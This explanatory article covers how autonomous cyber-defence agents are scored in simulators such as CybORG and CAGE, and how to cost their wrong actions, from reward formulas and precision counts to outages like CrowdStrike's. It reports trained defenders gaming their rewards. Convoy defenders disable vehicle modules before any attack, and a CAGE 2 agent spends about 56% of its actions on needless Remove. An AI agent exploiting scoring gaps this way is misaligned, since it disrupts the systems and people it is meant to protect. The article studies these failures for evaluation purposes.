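# Evaluating autonomous cyber-defence agents whose wrong actions can stop critical processes, and reviewing their decisions after an incident

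## Automated network defenders and their actions

An autonomous cyber-defence agent is a program that watches a computer network, judges where an intruder may have broken in, and responds without waiting for a person's approval. It may end a running program, wipe a machine and restore it from a clean copy, or cut one part of the network off from another. Any of these actions can drive out an intruder, but they can also halt a critical process, whether or not an intruder was on the machine. A critical process is a program or service whose loss stops work that the organisation depends on. Research papers call the defending agent a "blue agent" and the attacker a "red agent", after the two sides in a military exercise.

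### From alert to response

Suppose an employee opens a malicious attachment. The attacker's program starts on that machine, looks for other machines nearby and tries to get into them. At some point a monitoring tool raises an alert, which joins a queue in the security operations centre, the team that watches for attacks. An analyst there checks the logs, decides whether the alert is real and orders a response. The analyst is usually short of time, because an intrusion can spread from machine to machine in minutes (Rice, Park and Kwasinski, 2026, *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*) and most alerts are noise.

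Organisations have therefore handed part of the job to playbooks, scripts that fix the response to each alert in advance, such as "if this alert appears, isolate that machine". Playbooks suit a familiar infection on one laptop better than a spreading attack, where the right move depends on the moves before it. Vyas, Mavroudis and Burnap (2025), in *Towards the Deployment of Realistic Autonomous Cyber Network Defence*, give the example of ransomware that has already reached part of a network. The response has to contain it first, by disconnecting infected machines or dividing the network, then clean those machines and recover their data from backups in an order that avoids reinfection. At each step, an automated defender uses everything observed so far to choose which action to take next and on which machine, or whether to do nothing.

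Automated defenders differ in how they choose actions. *COHORT* (2026) describes four types: scripted agents, which run fixed sequences; planning agents, which reason over a model of the network that they keep up to date; agents trained by reinforcement learning; and agents built on large language models, which can state reasons for their actions. Rice and colleagues report that reinforcement learning has become the main method over the past five years.

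### Policy, reward and return

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. At each step, the defender receives an observation, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, and is now usually a neural network. The return is the sum of the rewards over one run, or episode. Training adjusts the policy to make actions that tended to precede high returns more likely. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form of the return as G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where a discount factor γ below 1 gives later rewards less weight.

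CAGE Challenge 2, one of a series of public competitions for simulated defenders, supplies a small example. Kiely, Bowman and colleagues (2023), in *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment*, set out the formula that scored each step:

reward = −0.1 × (h − 1) − s − b − 10 × i

Here h and s are the numbers of ordinary machines and servers under the attacker's full control. The term b is 1 if the defender has just used Restore, the action that resets a machine to a clean state, and i is 1 if the attacker has just disrupted the most important server. Each is 0 otherwise. The "− 1" is there because the attacker always keeps one starting machine.

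In an undiscounted 30-step episode where the attacker seizes a second ordinary machine at step 5 and goes no further, a defender that never reacts loses 0.1 on each of the 26 steps from then on, for a return of −2.6. A defender that restores the machine at step 6 loses 0.1 and then 1, for a return of −1.1. If the machine was clean and the defender received a false alert, leaving the machine alone gives a return of 0 and restoring it gives −1.

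The defender cannot tell which of these episodes it is in. The true state of the network is what an attacker actually controls, and the defender has only an observation of it. A single workstation disk may contain a terabyte of information, Hicks and colleagues note, so the network has to be summarised before any program can use it. In CAGE 2 the whole observation is 52 bits, four for each of 13 machines, according to *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026). Specialists call this partial observation, and it means the defender has to choose every response without being certain what the attacker controls. At step 6 of the example, ignoring a real compromise would lose 2.5 points over the 25 steps that remain, while Restore loses 1 point whether or not the compromise is real. Restore is therefore the better choice once the chance of a real compromise passes 40%. A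 risk of the attack spreading to servers would lower that threshold.

By the same arithmetic, Restore is never worthwhile in the last nine steps, however certain the compromise, because too few steps remain to recover the point it loses. Hicks and colleagues warn about this bias towards short-term gains in training with fixed-length episodes. A working computer network does not reset after step 30. In a trained neural network, the 40% threshold exists only in the combined effect of many numerical weights, so someone inspecting the network would not find it written down.

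### CybORG and the CAGE networks

A defence agent that learns from its mistakes must train where they do no harm. Most of the field uses CybORG, a simulator from Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, which Standen, Lucas and colleagues introduced in *CybORG* (2021). At each step, every agent picks an action, the simulator works out the new state, and each agent receives only the part of that state its tools could plausibly reveal. The designers defined every action both as a change in the simulated state and as a real command for virtual machines in a cloud service, so an agent can train quickly in the simulation and then act on real software.

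Standen and colleagues trained 21 attackers in simulation for a network of three machines, then ran each ten times on virtual machines. Of the 210 runs, 139 (66%) succeeded. Almost half of the attackers succeeded every time and four never did. One failed, probably because it relied on a detail of the simulated observations that was missing from the real ones. The network was tiny and no defender took part, but a defender can develop the same kind of dependence, and its failures on a live network could cause outages.

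In CAGE 2, the defender protects an imaginary factory with 13 machines in three subnets (sections of a network separated by firewalls). One subnet has five user machines, another has three enterprise servers and the defender's own machine, and the last has three operational machines and the operational server, which the factory needs to function. The attacker starts on a user machine. It repeatedly finds machines, identifies the services they run, exploits a weakness and gains root access (full administrative control), and finally disrupts the operational server. Kiely and colleagues describe three scripted attackers. "B-line" knows the layout and takes the shortest route, "Meander" explores one subnet at a time, and "Sleep" does nothing, which tests whether a defender leaves a healthy network alone. The defender has 145 possible actions. Two need no target, and the rest come from eleven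 types of action that can each be applied to any of the 13 machines.

*CAGE Challenge 4* was released in 2024 by TTCP, a defence-research partnership of five English-speaking countries. It puts a simulated user on every machine, whereas the CAGE 2 formula has no term for users' ability to work. The setting is a military base with two deployed networks, a headquarters and a contractor's network, all connected by the internet. Each security zone has one to six servers and three to ten user machines, with the numbers redrawn for every episode. Four defenders each protect one deployed zone, and a fifth protects the whole headquarters. No defender protects the contractor's network, where the attacker starts and always keeps a foothold.

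Most of the defenders' score depends on the users. Users do local work or call on services elsewhere, and the team loses points when they fail, including when a user's machine is down because a defender is restoring it. The penalty depends on the mission phase. Each failure of local work in a deployed operational zone loses the team 1 point in the opening phase and 10 while that zone's mission is active.

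Users also make the evidence less clear. Occasionally a user falls for a phishing email and lets an attacker in, and about 1% of users' ordinary actions trigger a false alert. In a sample step from *Agents*, a CAGE Challenge tutorial for competitors, 29 of 48 users were active. At that level of activity, the network would produce a false alert roughly every three or four steps, or well over a hundred in a 500-step episode.

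### What each action interrupts

The competitions offer a short list of responses. The durations below are those of CAGE 4, in simulator steps.

| Action | What it does | Steps | What it would interrupt on a working network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyse | Examines one machine for files linked to recent alerts | 2 | Very little, though the attacker can advance in the meantime |
| Deploy decoy | Starts a fake service that no real user needs, so that any contact points to an attacker | 2 | Normally nothing, unless it takes memory or a network port from a real program |
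| Remove | Ends processes, and deletes files, that monitoring has flagged as malicious | 3 | Whatever the process was doing, and any program that relies on it, until it restarts |
| Restore | Resets the machine to a known clean state | 5 | All work on the machine, anything saved since the clean copy, and every service other machines draw from it |
| Isolation (block traffic) | Cuts traffic between two zones | 1 | Every legitimate connection across that boundary, for as long as the block stands |

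In CAGE 2, Remove works only while the attacker lacks root access; after that, only Restore gets the attacker out. Analyse is an easy way to find out more before choosing between them. According to Vyas and colleagues, routine monitoring in CAGE 2 misses about 5 in 100 infections, whereas Analyse always finds them. But Analyse takes time, and in CAGE 4 a defender cannot cancel an action once it has begun, so a mistaken Restore runs its full five steps.

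Hicks and colleagues point out that on real networks, isolating or restoring a machine may take seconds, minutes or longer, and may overlap with other work. *Towards Production-Worthy Simulation for Autonomous Cyber Operations* (2025) adds that CybORG lacks the range of actions open to human defenders. An analyst might lock one account or block a single connection, but an automated defender without those options has to take a broader action, which can do more harm.

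### Three kinds of error

A defender can err by acting on a clean machine, by leaving a compromised machine alone, or by responding too strongly to a real compromise, for instance by restoring a server when Remove would have ended the attacker's limited foothold. Needless and excessive responses are both wrong actions because the defender itself causes the loss, whereas the loss from a missed compromise comes from the attacker. A defender that responds to weaker evidence will miss fewer intrusions but interrupt more healthy machines.

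Security software was responding needlessly long before anyone trained an autonomous defender. On 21 April 2010 the antivirus company McAfee issued a routine update to its signatures, the patterns its product uses to recognise known malware. The update wrongly labelled svchost.exe, a legitimate Windows file, as a virus. Krebs on Security (2010) explained that malware often hides inside this process, which makes the suspicion understandable, but many legitimate programs also run through it, so quarantining it is dangerous. *McAfee DAT 5958 Issues* (2010), an alert from the US government's computer emergency team, US-CERT, reported that the fault affected computers running Windows XP with Service Pack 3. Microsoft (2010) warned that once the antivirus program had quarantined the file, the machine would restart repeatedly and might crash.

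Automation made the damage more widespread and harder to undo. Companies used a central McAfee tool to update all their computers, and DShield's *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues* reported that the tool appeared to have spread the bad file faster. The same tool could not reverse the mistake because the affected machines had lost their network connections.

The McAfee failure came from a faulty signature, not a learned policy, and McAfee could trace it to one bad pattern and replace that pattern. A learned agent could also misidentify a process that other programs need, act against it automatically, and repeat the mistake wherever the same software runs. The simulated scoring does not capture this kind of mistake. The nearest equivalent in CAGE 2 is a Remove action on a clean machine, which the scoring formula does not penalise.

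### How far deployment has got

Playbooks already isolate and reinstall machines in production without human involvement. No one appears to have reported a learned defender doing the same. Rice and colleagues wrote in 2026 that they knew of no production defender whose response policy came from reinforcement learning. A company could be running one without disclosing it, but the published evidence comes almost entirely from simulators and small test networks.

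Some of those tests have moved closer to real conditions. The British defence programme Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence aimed for what Frazer-Nash's *ARCD Newsletter* (2025) calls "Full Auto" defence of military platforms. As the programme entered its final year, the newsletter described several of its products as ready to support human defenders, a more modest role. The programme also tried to move a defender from a simulator to a real system, and Hicks and colleagues relay that this had some success after a good deal of engineering. Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026), in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, have since tested learned defenders on a virtualised network with simulated users and compared them with human operators.

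Vyas and colleagues listed what an automated defender would need before an organisation could deploy it. It should cope with changes in network structure, maintain its performance outside the simulator, keep learning as threats change, work with other agents, withstand attacks on its own algorithm, and justify its decisions. They checked 15 published projects on defence in purpose-built networks. All 15 could plan a sequence of responses. Three met the requirement to carry performance over from simulation to real deployment, and none met the requirements for continual learning or for training against attacks on the algorithm. Only two could explain their decisions. Vyas and colleagues consider this ability essential because a security operations centre will need certified agents before it puts any into service.

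## Putting a cost on a wrong action

To certify a defender, an organisation has to know how much damage the defender's mistakes could do. The cost of a wrong action is how much more it lost than the least disruptive response that would have worked. On a clean machine that response was to do nothing, so the full cost of a Restore counts as error. If an intruder held the machine and ending one process, at a cost of 3,000 euros, would have driven the intruder out, a Restore costing 17,000 euros wasted 14,000. These defence costs need a separate column from attack costs, which cover what the intruder destroys or steals.

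### From a list of services to a price

Putting a cost on a wrong action starts with a list of the services people rely on and the processes each one needs. *Quantitative Resilience Modeling for Autonomous Cyber Defense* (Cadet, Boboila and colleagues, 2025) uses a payroll system as an example. Employees open a web page, log in, enter their hours and fetch their payslips, so payroll needs a web server, an authentication server and a database server. If the authentication server stops, payroll stops, even if the other two run normally. Other services probably share the same login, so the list must also show everything that depends on each process. A list that named only servers would have omitted svchost.exe, the shared Windows process that McAfee's software quarantined in 2010.

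The next figure is the loss from an hour without each service. A business can often add up lost sales, idle wages and contract penalties, while a hospital or an army may have to use a rating instead. The figure changes over time, so payroll matters more on the day before payday. TTCP allowed for this in CAGE 4, where the penalty for failed work in an operational zone with an active mission is 10 points, the same as for an attacker's disruption of that zone. At headquarters, the penalty for failed work is 1 point in every phase.

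Someone then has to estimate how long each action interrupts each process. Sophos' *Automated response*, a manual page for a Linux security product, warns that killing processes automatically can affect how the machine functions, and strongly recommends dry runs before turning the feature on. A dry run can show which processes the software would have ended, but not how long they would take to come back, because it doesn't stop them. To measure that, the team has to time a real restart, or a real restore from backup, until users can work again.

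Recovery also takes staff time. *Identify and Terminate Suspicious Processes CM0023*, guidance from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, tells responders to copy the system or the process's memory before ending a suspicious process, and to end it only if the repair cannot begin otherwise. It also tells them to consider what would happen if they stopped a legitimate process that an attacker had hijacked. A defender that skips the copying saves staff time but leaves a later investigator with less evidence.

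Knock-on failures add to the cost. A restored database may be missing the morning's orders, and programs that lost their connection to it may need restarting by hand. It is easy to count some of these costs twice. For example, if the hourly figure already includes the wages of idle staff, the recovery figure should not include them again.

The last step is to estimate the loss the action averts, which is the damage the intruder would have done without the action minus the damage the intruder still does after it. If an analyst would have caught the intruder an hour later anyway, only that hour's damage counts.

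### When acting pays

The figures in this example are invented. A wholesaler's order server loses 8,000 euros for every hour it is down. Restoring it takes two hours and 1,000 euros of labour, so a Restore costs 17,000. If an attacker really controls the server, the Restore averts a loss of 80,000. Where p is the probability that the server is compromised,

expected gain = p × 80,000 − 17,000

The expected gain from acting is zero when p is 17,000 ÷ 80,000, or 21.25%, and acting is better than waiting only above that threshold. When p is 45%, the expected gain is 19,000 euros.

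The 80,000 can only be an estimate. If the true figure could be anywhere from 40,000 to 160,000, the threshold could be anywhere from 42.5% down to about 10.6%. At 45% the wholesaler should act whatever the true figure is, so rough estimates are good enough. At 30% the right choice depends on the true figure, so it is worth taking the time to refine the estimates.

The wholesaler could also check the server first, as a CAGE defender can with Analyse. The server is clean in 55% of cases, so a check that always gave the right answer would save 9,350 euros on average by avoiding needless 17,000-euro Restores. But a real intruder does extra damage during the check. Leaving aside the cost of the analyst's time, checking first saves money on average if that damage is less than about 20,800 euros per real compromise.

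An outage of a second server costs 60,000 euros an hour. With the same two hours and the same labour, a Restore costs 121,000. If it still averts only 80,000, the expected loss at a 45% probability of compromise is 85,000, and even a certain compromise would not justify the Restore. The wholesaler needs a milder action. Suppose cutting the server's connection to one suspicious address interrupts work for ten minutes, takes 1,000 euros of labour and stops the attack seven times in ten. This costs 11,000 and averts 56,000 on average when the compromise is real. The threshold is just under 20%, and at 45% the expected gain is 14,200.

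The weakness of this comparison is that it keeps the averted loss at 80,000 euros. An attacker can probably do great harm by stopping a server that costs so much to lose. If the intruder would have shut it down for a full day, the averted loss is 1.44 million euros and the threshold for a Restore falls to 8.4%. A team that uses one averted loss for every server will make its defender act too rarely on the servers that matter most.

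This calculation also needs a value for p, the probability of compromise. A learned policy normally doesn't provide one, because it outputs preferences among actions. A team could estimate p from its own records as the share of past alerts of the same kind that turned out to be real, and update the estimate as new cases close.

### Flat charges in the simulators

Simulators reduce the whole calculation to a few numbers. The simplest form is a fixed points penalty each time the defender uses an action. Yawning Titan, a British simulator that represents a network as nodes and links, uses such penalties. *Defending the unknown* (Acuto, Maskell and D., 2023), a study of how effectively trained defenders cope with unfamiliar networks, lists them. The table shows them alongside those of the CAGE competitions.

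| Action | CAGE 2 | CAGE 4 | Yawning Titan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore a machine | 1 | 1, plus penalties when users cannot work | 1, with a possible further penalty if the machine was safe |
| Remove malicious processes | 0 | 0 | No such action |
| Isolate | No such action | 0, plus penalties when users cannot connect | 10 |
| Place a decoy | 0 | 0 | 8 |

In Yawning Titan, the penalty for isolating one machine is ten times the penalty for a Restore. In CAGE 4, cutting off a whole zone carries no penalty until a user tries to connect across the boundary. Either design could be sensible for some network, but defenders trained under them will learn different habits. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, object that detailed reward formulas assign potentially arbitrary relative weights to actions and network states. In CAGE 2, for instance, the penalty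 for a Restore equals that for leaving one workstation in the attacker's hands for ten steps, and is a tenth of that for one disruption of the operational server. An organisation would have to check such weights against its own losses before trusting the total score.

A flat penalty is also the same for a spare laptop and the operational server. Claypoole, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms*, argue that the penalty for an action should depend on the users it affects. CAGE 4 partly does this. Suppose a user tries twice to work during a five-step Restore. In an operational zone with an active mission, the team loses 20 points for the failed work and 1 for the Restore, or 21 in total. For the same interruption in the opening phase, it loses 2 and 1, or 3 in total.

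Rice and colleagues found that the fixed one-point penalty for a Restore is labelled in the simulator's code as a flat penalty for downtime, but is missing from the competition's published reward tables. If the defender orders a Restore while still busy with another action, the simulator discards the order but still deducts the point. Over an episode, these one-point penalties add up to about two-fifths of one leading defender's losses.

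A charge that runs for as long as the interruption lasts is closer to how outages work. Nyberg and Johnson (2023), in *Learning automated defense strategies using graph-based cyber attack simulations*, used one in a simulator where the defender protects targets by switching on defences, each of which blocks some of the attacker's routes. The reward at each step is

reward = −(cost per defence × defences switched on) − (cost per target × targets lost at this step)

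The defender loses points once when it loses a target, but at every step while a defence stays on. With a penalty of 1 per step for each defence, blocking a route for 50 steps loses 50 points. Nyberg and Johnson explain that without this penalty, the best strategy would be to shut off access to the entire system immediately, which would stop the attacker but also leave users unable to work.

Their version also has gaps. Every defence carries the same penalty, whatever it interrupts, and the defender cannot switch a defence off again. An episode ends as soon as the attacker has no moves left, so the penalties stop then, whereas on a working network the outage would continue until somebody reconnected the system.

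Bates and colleagues found evidence that a defender can learn to use Restore sparingly without a penalty for it. They trained defenders on a faster version of CAGE 2, with 25 training runs for each reward. One reward gave a point for every step on which the network was clean and the attacker had got no further than the user machines. Defenders trained on it used Restore more sparingly than those trained on the standard formula, which penalises Restore. This is likely because a defender gets one action per step, so a needless Restore already wastes a turn.

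The same defenders let the attacker disrupt the operational server 0.28 times per episode, compared with 0.03 for those trained on the standard formula. In a factory that depends on that server, the difference could easily outweigh the benefit of fewer Restores. A reward that trains a defender well may therefore not be a fair measure of the cost of its actions. An organisation can assign those costs afterwards from the record, whatever reward it used in training.

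### The missing charge for Remove

Neither CAGE 2 nor CAGE 4 penalises an agent for using Remove, so anyone reading a CAGE score needs to know whether Remove can stop a legitimate process in the simulation.

The official descriptions of the Remove action differ. TTCP's overview of CAGE 4 says that Remove attempts to stop every process that monitoring has identified as malicious. Since ordinary users set off false alerts, that wording would allow Remove to end a legitimate program. In CybORG's code reference, CAGE Challenge's *Remove* describes a narrower action, which ends any session that the attacker holds with ordinary user rights, as if the defender had typed the command to kill it. The page mentions no effect on anyone else's processes. It also describes as unrealistic its assumption that an attacker with full control can always survive the command.

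According to the code reference, a mistaken Remove only wastes time in the simulator. A tutorial for competitors, also titled CAGE Challenge's *Remove*, shows such a mistake. In one run, the attacker has full control of a server, which Remove cannot undo. The defender uses Remove and receives the same success report as for a Remove that worked, but the attacker is still there. In principle, CAGE 4 could register a stopped service through the users who failed to reach it, but only if Remove actually stopped the service.

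Training under these rules does little to discourage careless use of Remove. Claypoole and colleagues examined two defenders entered in CAGE 2 and found that one of them spent about 56% of its actions on Remove, almost none of them useful. The simulator barely penalised this. On a company's servers, each needless use could stop a database or a payment program, a risk that nobody had measured. Even a good CAGE score cannot show whether a defender would stop legitimate processes. Testing for this would require a simulator in which legitimate programs run, depend on one another and take time to restart.

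### Ratings and resilience over time

Many organisations rate their systems for confidentiality (keeping data secret), integrity (keeping data correct) and availability (keeping services running). These ratings help distinguish the harm of acting from the harm of not acting. Restoring a customer database reduces availability during the restore, and damages integrity if the latest entries are lost. Leaving an intruder in the database mostly threatens confidentiality. The cyber-range study by Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues also uses cost ratings.

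Ratings are quick to collect and need no financial records. But a harm rated 4 is not necessarily twice as bad as one rated 2, so evaluators must decide what each step on the scale is worth before they can calculate an act-or-wait threshold. Ratings also don't record duration, so an hour's outage and a day's outage look the same unless someone rates them separately.

Cadet and colleagues turned ratings into a measure that follows an attack over time. They divide an episode into windows and calculate the drop in resilience for each:

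ΔR = Σᵢ wᵢ Σⱼ Nⱼ × cost(i, j)

Here i stands for a goal (confidentiality, integrity or availability) and j for a critical server. Nⱼ is the number of steps in the window on which the attacker disrupted server j, and cost(i, j) is the harm that one disruption of that server does to goal i. The weights wᵢ add up to 1 and reflect how much the organisation values each goal. ΔR is largest when the attacker disrupts, at every step, the server whose disruption does the most harm. Dividing ΔR by this maximum gives a number between 0 and 1.

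Suppose the attacker disrupts a web server on 20 steps of a 100-step window. The server matters for availability and integrity, every cost is 1, and the three goals have equal weight. Then ΔR is 20 × ⅔, or about 13.3 out of a possible 100, which is a drop of 0.13. If the organisation raises the weight on availability to 0.8 and lowers the other two to 0.1 each, the same attack gives a drop of 0.18.

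Cadet and colleagues extended CAGE 2 to generate varied networks, each with three critical servers, and tested five defenders over 100 episodes. When the defender only monitored the network, the attacker disrupted critical servers an average of 964 times per episode. A scripted defender that restored suspicious machines reduced this to 837, and an ordinary learned policy reduced it to 99. Forcing the learned policy to choose a recovery action whenever it found signs of compromise reduced the average to 29. Adding decoys in advance reduced it to 2.

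The totals alone would have produced that ranking, but the windows also show the shape of the attack. Against the ordinary learned policy, the attacker usually gained ground early and lost it again later. When the researchers grouped the 100 attacks by shape, 16 formed a cluster in which resilience fell by about 0.4 at its worst, twice the average. An operator could look for what those attacks had in common.

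The formula leaves out the damage the defender itself does. Nⱼ counts only successful disruptions by the attacker. A server that is offline because the defender is restoring it adds nothing to ΔR, although users cannot reach it then either. A defender that kept all three servers permanently switched off would get a perfect score on this measure. The reward used in training did include a penalty of 1 for each Restore, but the resilience measure omits it. Adding a second count, for steps on which the defender's action made a server unavailable, would fix this with little extra work.

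Dividing by the largest possible value can also mislead. If the organisation doubles the importance of the authentication server for confidentiality and availability, the maximum rises, and the drop for the web-server attack above shrinks from 0.13 to 0.08 under equal weights, even though the web server's users have lost just as much. The measure works for comparing defenders under one set of costs, but comparisons between two sets of costs need the undivided figures.

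### What outages from defensive software have cost

Money is a common unit for all these losses, if someone can estimate them. No organisation appears to have published the cost of an outage caused by a learned defender. The nearest evidence comes from conventional security software.

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to its monitoring software for Windows, which crashed 8.5 million computers around the world, by Microsoft's estimate. Five days later Parametrix, an insurer that specialises in technology outages, estimated the direct loss to the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion. This figure came from modelling, because companies had had little time to work out their own losses. Parametrix expected insurance to cover 10% to 20% of the loss.

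Delta Air Lines later reported its losses to the US financial regulator. It lost about $380 million in revenue, mostly through refunds and compensation, and spent an extra $170 million, mainly on stranded customers and crews. Savings of about $50 million on unused fuel offset part of this. Delta was preparing legal claims at the time, so it had an incentive to count its losses in full. Even so, its total is more than three times the $143 million that Parametrix had estimated for the average airline. Delta recovered more slowly than its competitors, which could not have been predicted from an industry average.

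Losses can continue long after the original fault ends. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update after 78 minutes, but Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, partly because its crew-tracking software could not keep up with the changes. An estimate that multiplied an hourly loss by those 78 minutes would have missed nearly all of Delta's losses.

CrowdStrike's failure crashed millions of machines at once, so it is little help in estimating the cost of one mistaken Restore, but it does show why losses from a repeated mistake may grow faster than the number of machines. Suppose a defender at the invented wholesaler wrongly wipes ten servers that each cost 8,000 euros an hour while down. If one engineer has to repair them in turn, at two hours each, the first is down for two hours and the last for twenty. Together they are down for 110 hours, and the total cost is 890,000 euros. Ten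 separate mistakes, each repaired before the next, would have caused 20 hours of downtime and cost 170,000 euros.

### Harms that a single figure hides

An expected-cost formula can include harm that money cannot undo, such as an injury or the loss of a process's memory contents, which investigators cannot recover once the process has ended. If an agent's action has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a fatal collision, and someone values that collision at 10 million euros, the formula adds 1,000 euros to the cost of the action, the same as an hour or two of overtime in the IT department. That figure may be correct as an average and still be a poor basis for letting the agent take the risk unsupervised.

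This problem is most serious in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. Cheah, Stone and colleagues, in *Towards autonomous cyber-defence*, studied a simulated convoy of military vehicles in which an automated vehicle follows one driven by a person. The attacker takes over an onboard electronic module and sends false position messages to lead the convoy off course. Defenders attached to the modules can block messages, disconnect a module, cut its power or reset the navigation system.

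Cheah and colleagues scored the defenders by the outcome of the mission. A vehicle that arrives on time with its cargo earns 5 points, a late one with its cargo earns 4, one without cargo earns 2 and one that never arrives earns 0. They describe these numbers as arbitrary for now. The scheme avoids having to score every action and ties the result to the convoy's purpose. However, it has no separate score for a collision, or for a vehicle that travels without a working safety function but still arrives.

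All the defenders soon learned to disable or block modules at the very start, before any attack. The scoring did not penalise lost functions, so this was a sound strategy, and Cheah and colleagues had to change the training to get any other behaviour. A later test combined one defender that could disconnect modules with another that could reset the navigation. The pair succeeded against attacks from two of three sources. When the attack came from the third, a positioning module, the first defender disconnected the distance sensor instead, and the run scored 0.

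That run gets the same score as one in which a vehicle failed to arrive. On a road, a following vehicle may need its distance sensor to avoid hitting the one in front, so the wrong disconnection could be far worse than a lost delivery. Cheah and colleagues point out that a defence that filters messages to the engine can create a danger of its own, and that an emergency-brake signal is always unusual but not necessarily an attack. A defender that treats unusual signals as hostile could therefore block the brakes in an emergency.

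One remedy is to measure each kind of harm separately. xaiqo's *Blue Team Action Catalogue*, the manual for a simulated security team, gives the defender one budget for energy and another for money, and records business downtime on its own scale. Replacing the keys of the network's login system takes 5,000 of the 10,000 units of money and adds 1,500 to downtime. A convoy could have a fixed safety limit that prevents the defender from disconnecting a sensor the vehicle needs while moving, however much time or cargo that would save.

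Cheah and colleagues plan to add a reward for keeping the vehicle's systems available. That should discourage defenders from disabling modules before an attack. But if the reward counts every module equally, a defender will get the same reward for keeping the media player available as for keeping the distance sensor available.

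## Counting correct and wrong actions

An evaluator can penalise a defender for a wrong action only if the action is known to be wrong. This is possible in a simulator because the program running the test tracks the true state of every machine at every step. The evaluator compares each action with that state and counts how often the defender was right.

### Sorting actions by what the attacker held

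As an example with invented numbers, suppose a defender guards 1,000 machines. An attacker has ordinary user rights on 60 of them and full control of another 40. The defender goes through the network once, choosing Restore, Remove or no action for each machine.

| What the attacker holds | Restore | Remove | No action | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 | 60 | 810 | 900 |
| User rights | 25 | 20 | 15 | 60 |
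| Full control | 25 | 10 | 5 | 40 |
| Total | 80 | 90 | 830 | 1,000 |

A Restore is a true positive if the attacker was on the machine and a false positive if the machine was clean. Precision is the share of actions that are true positives:

precision = true positives ÷ (true positives + false positives)

Precision for Restore is 50 ÷ 80, or 62.5%. Remove needs a stricter rule because it cannot dislodge an attacker who has full control. If only the Removes that could work count as correct, precision is 20 ÷ 90, or 22%. Counting Removes on any compromised machine as correct raises it to 30 ÷ 90, or 33%.

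A false negative is a compromised machine that the defender left alone, and a true negative is a clean one that it left alone. Recall is the share of compromised machines on which the defender acted, here 80 of 100. The false-positive rate is the share of clean machines on which it acted, here 90 of 900, or 10%. Under the stricter rule for Remove, the ten machines where Remove failed count as missed, and recall drops to 70%.

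In longer tests, if an attacker stays on one machine for 40 steps, counting 40 misses would let that machine dominate the result. Counting each compromise once and measuring its length separately is clearer. Time to recovery is the number of steps between the attacker's arrival on a machine and the attacker's removal. An average over recovered machines leaves out those the attacker still held at the end of the test, which may be the worst ones, so the evaluator should also report how many there were.

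### Precision depends on how much is compromised

If we count Restore and Remove together and accept any compromised machine as a correct target, the defender in the table has a precision of 80 ÷ 170, or 47%. If the attacker held only 10 of the 1,000 machines, and the defender's recall stayed at 80% and its false-positive rate at 10%, it would act correctly on 8 machines and needlessly on 99, for a precision of 7.5%. With the same rates and 500 compromised machines, it would act correctly on 400 and needlessly on 50, for a precision of 89%.

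The share of machines that are compromised depends partly on the defender. If it clears machines slowly, compromises accumulate and more of its actions hit a compromised machine by chance. A defender that chose its targets at random would have a precision equal to this share, which makes the share a natural baseline for precision.

The number of actions matters just as much. In the example, a defender that restored one compromised machine and then stopped would have 100% precision but 1% recall. A defender with 90% precision that carries out 1,000 Restores interrupts 100 clean machines, while one with 50% precision that carries out 20 interrupts 10.

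### Two defenders with the same reward

Singh, Rathbun and colleagues (2024), in *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Network Defense*, published such counts for four defenders in CAGE 4. They call a Restore or a Remove a recovery. H-MARL Expert and H-MARL Meta each have a controller that chooses among specialised policies. The controller follows a fixed rule in Expert and is a trained network in Meta. H-MARL Collective trains the controller and the policies together, and MARL Decentralized gives each agent a single ordinary policy. The counts are averages over 100 episodes.

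| Defender | Useful recoveries | Wasted recoveries | Precision | Mean steps to recover | Clean machines | Disruptions of the critical service | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H-MARL Expert | 6.07 | 2.20 | 0.73 | 44.8 | 81% | 0.88 | −129.5 |
| H-MARL Meta | 5.79 | 3.74 | 0.61 | 62.6 | 77% | 1.14 | −181.6 |
| MARL Decentralized | 10.45 | 27.99 | 0.27 | 56.1 | 77% | 1.54 | −180.0 |
| H-MARL Collective | 3.41 | 5.79 | 0.37 | 35.5 | 85% | 1.93 | −255.6 |

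Meta and Decentralized earned equal rewards, but counting their actions shows that Decentralized wasted more than seven times as many recoveries as Meta. Singh and colleagues conclude that Meta is the more effective defender, partly because the attacker disrupted the critical service less often when Meta was defending. An organisation that is harmed by every interruption would probably agree. But Decentralized made nearly twice as many useful recoveries and cleared machines slightly faster, and both defenders kept the same share of machines clean.

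Collective's results show that counting clean machines is not enough to judge an agent. It had the cleanest network and the shortest recovery time, but also the worst reward and the most disruptions of the critical service. Each disruption subtracts at most 10 points, so disruptions account for less than 20 of the 256 points it lost. It probably lost most of the rest because users could not work.

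The recovery counts look like averages per agent, although this isn't stated in the paper. When Rice and colleagues ran the released version of H-MARL Expert, they counted about 37 Restores per episode for its team of five, or about seven per agent. The table lists about eight recoveries of both kinds combined. If the counts are per agent, the Decentralized team wasted about 140 recoveries per episode.

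### One set of Restores, two precisions

Rice and colleagues counted actions in most detail for KEEP, a defender that represents the network as a graph and came fifth in the CAGE 4 competition. Over 100 episodes, it averaged 77.1 Restores and 102.6 Removes per episode. Measured against the true state, 45.6% of the Restores were correct, or about 35 correct and 42 wrong per episode.

Only 24.1% of the Remove actions were correct, about 25 of them, against 78 that were wrong. This percentage is an upper limit, because the record did not identify the machines where the attacker had full control and Remove would have failed.

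On average, the attacker held 18.9% of the machines that KEEP could act on, so KEEP's Restores were about 2.4 times as accurate as random choice, but its Removes were only about 1.3 times as accurate. If the baseline also included the contractor's network, where no defender can act, the attacker's share would be 24.0%, and KEEP's Removes would look no better than chance.

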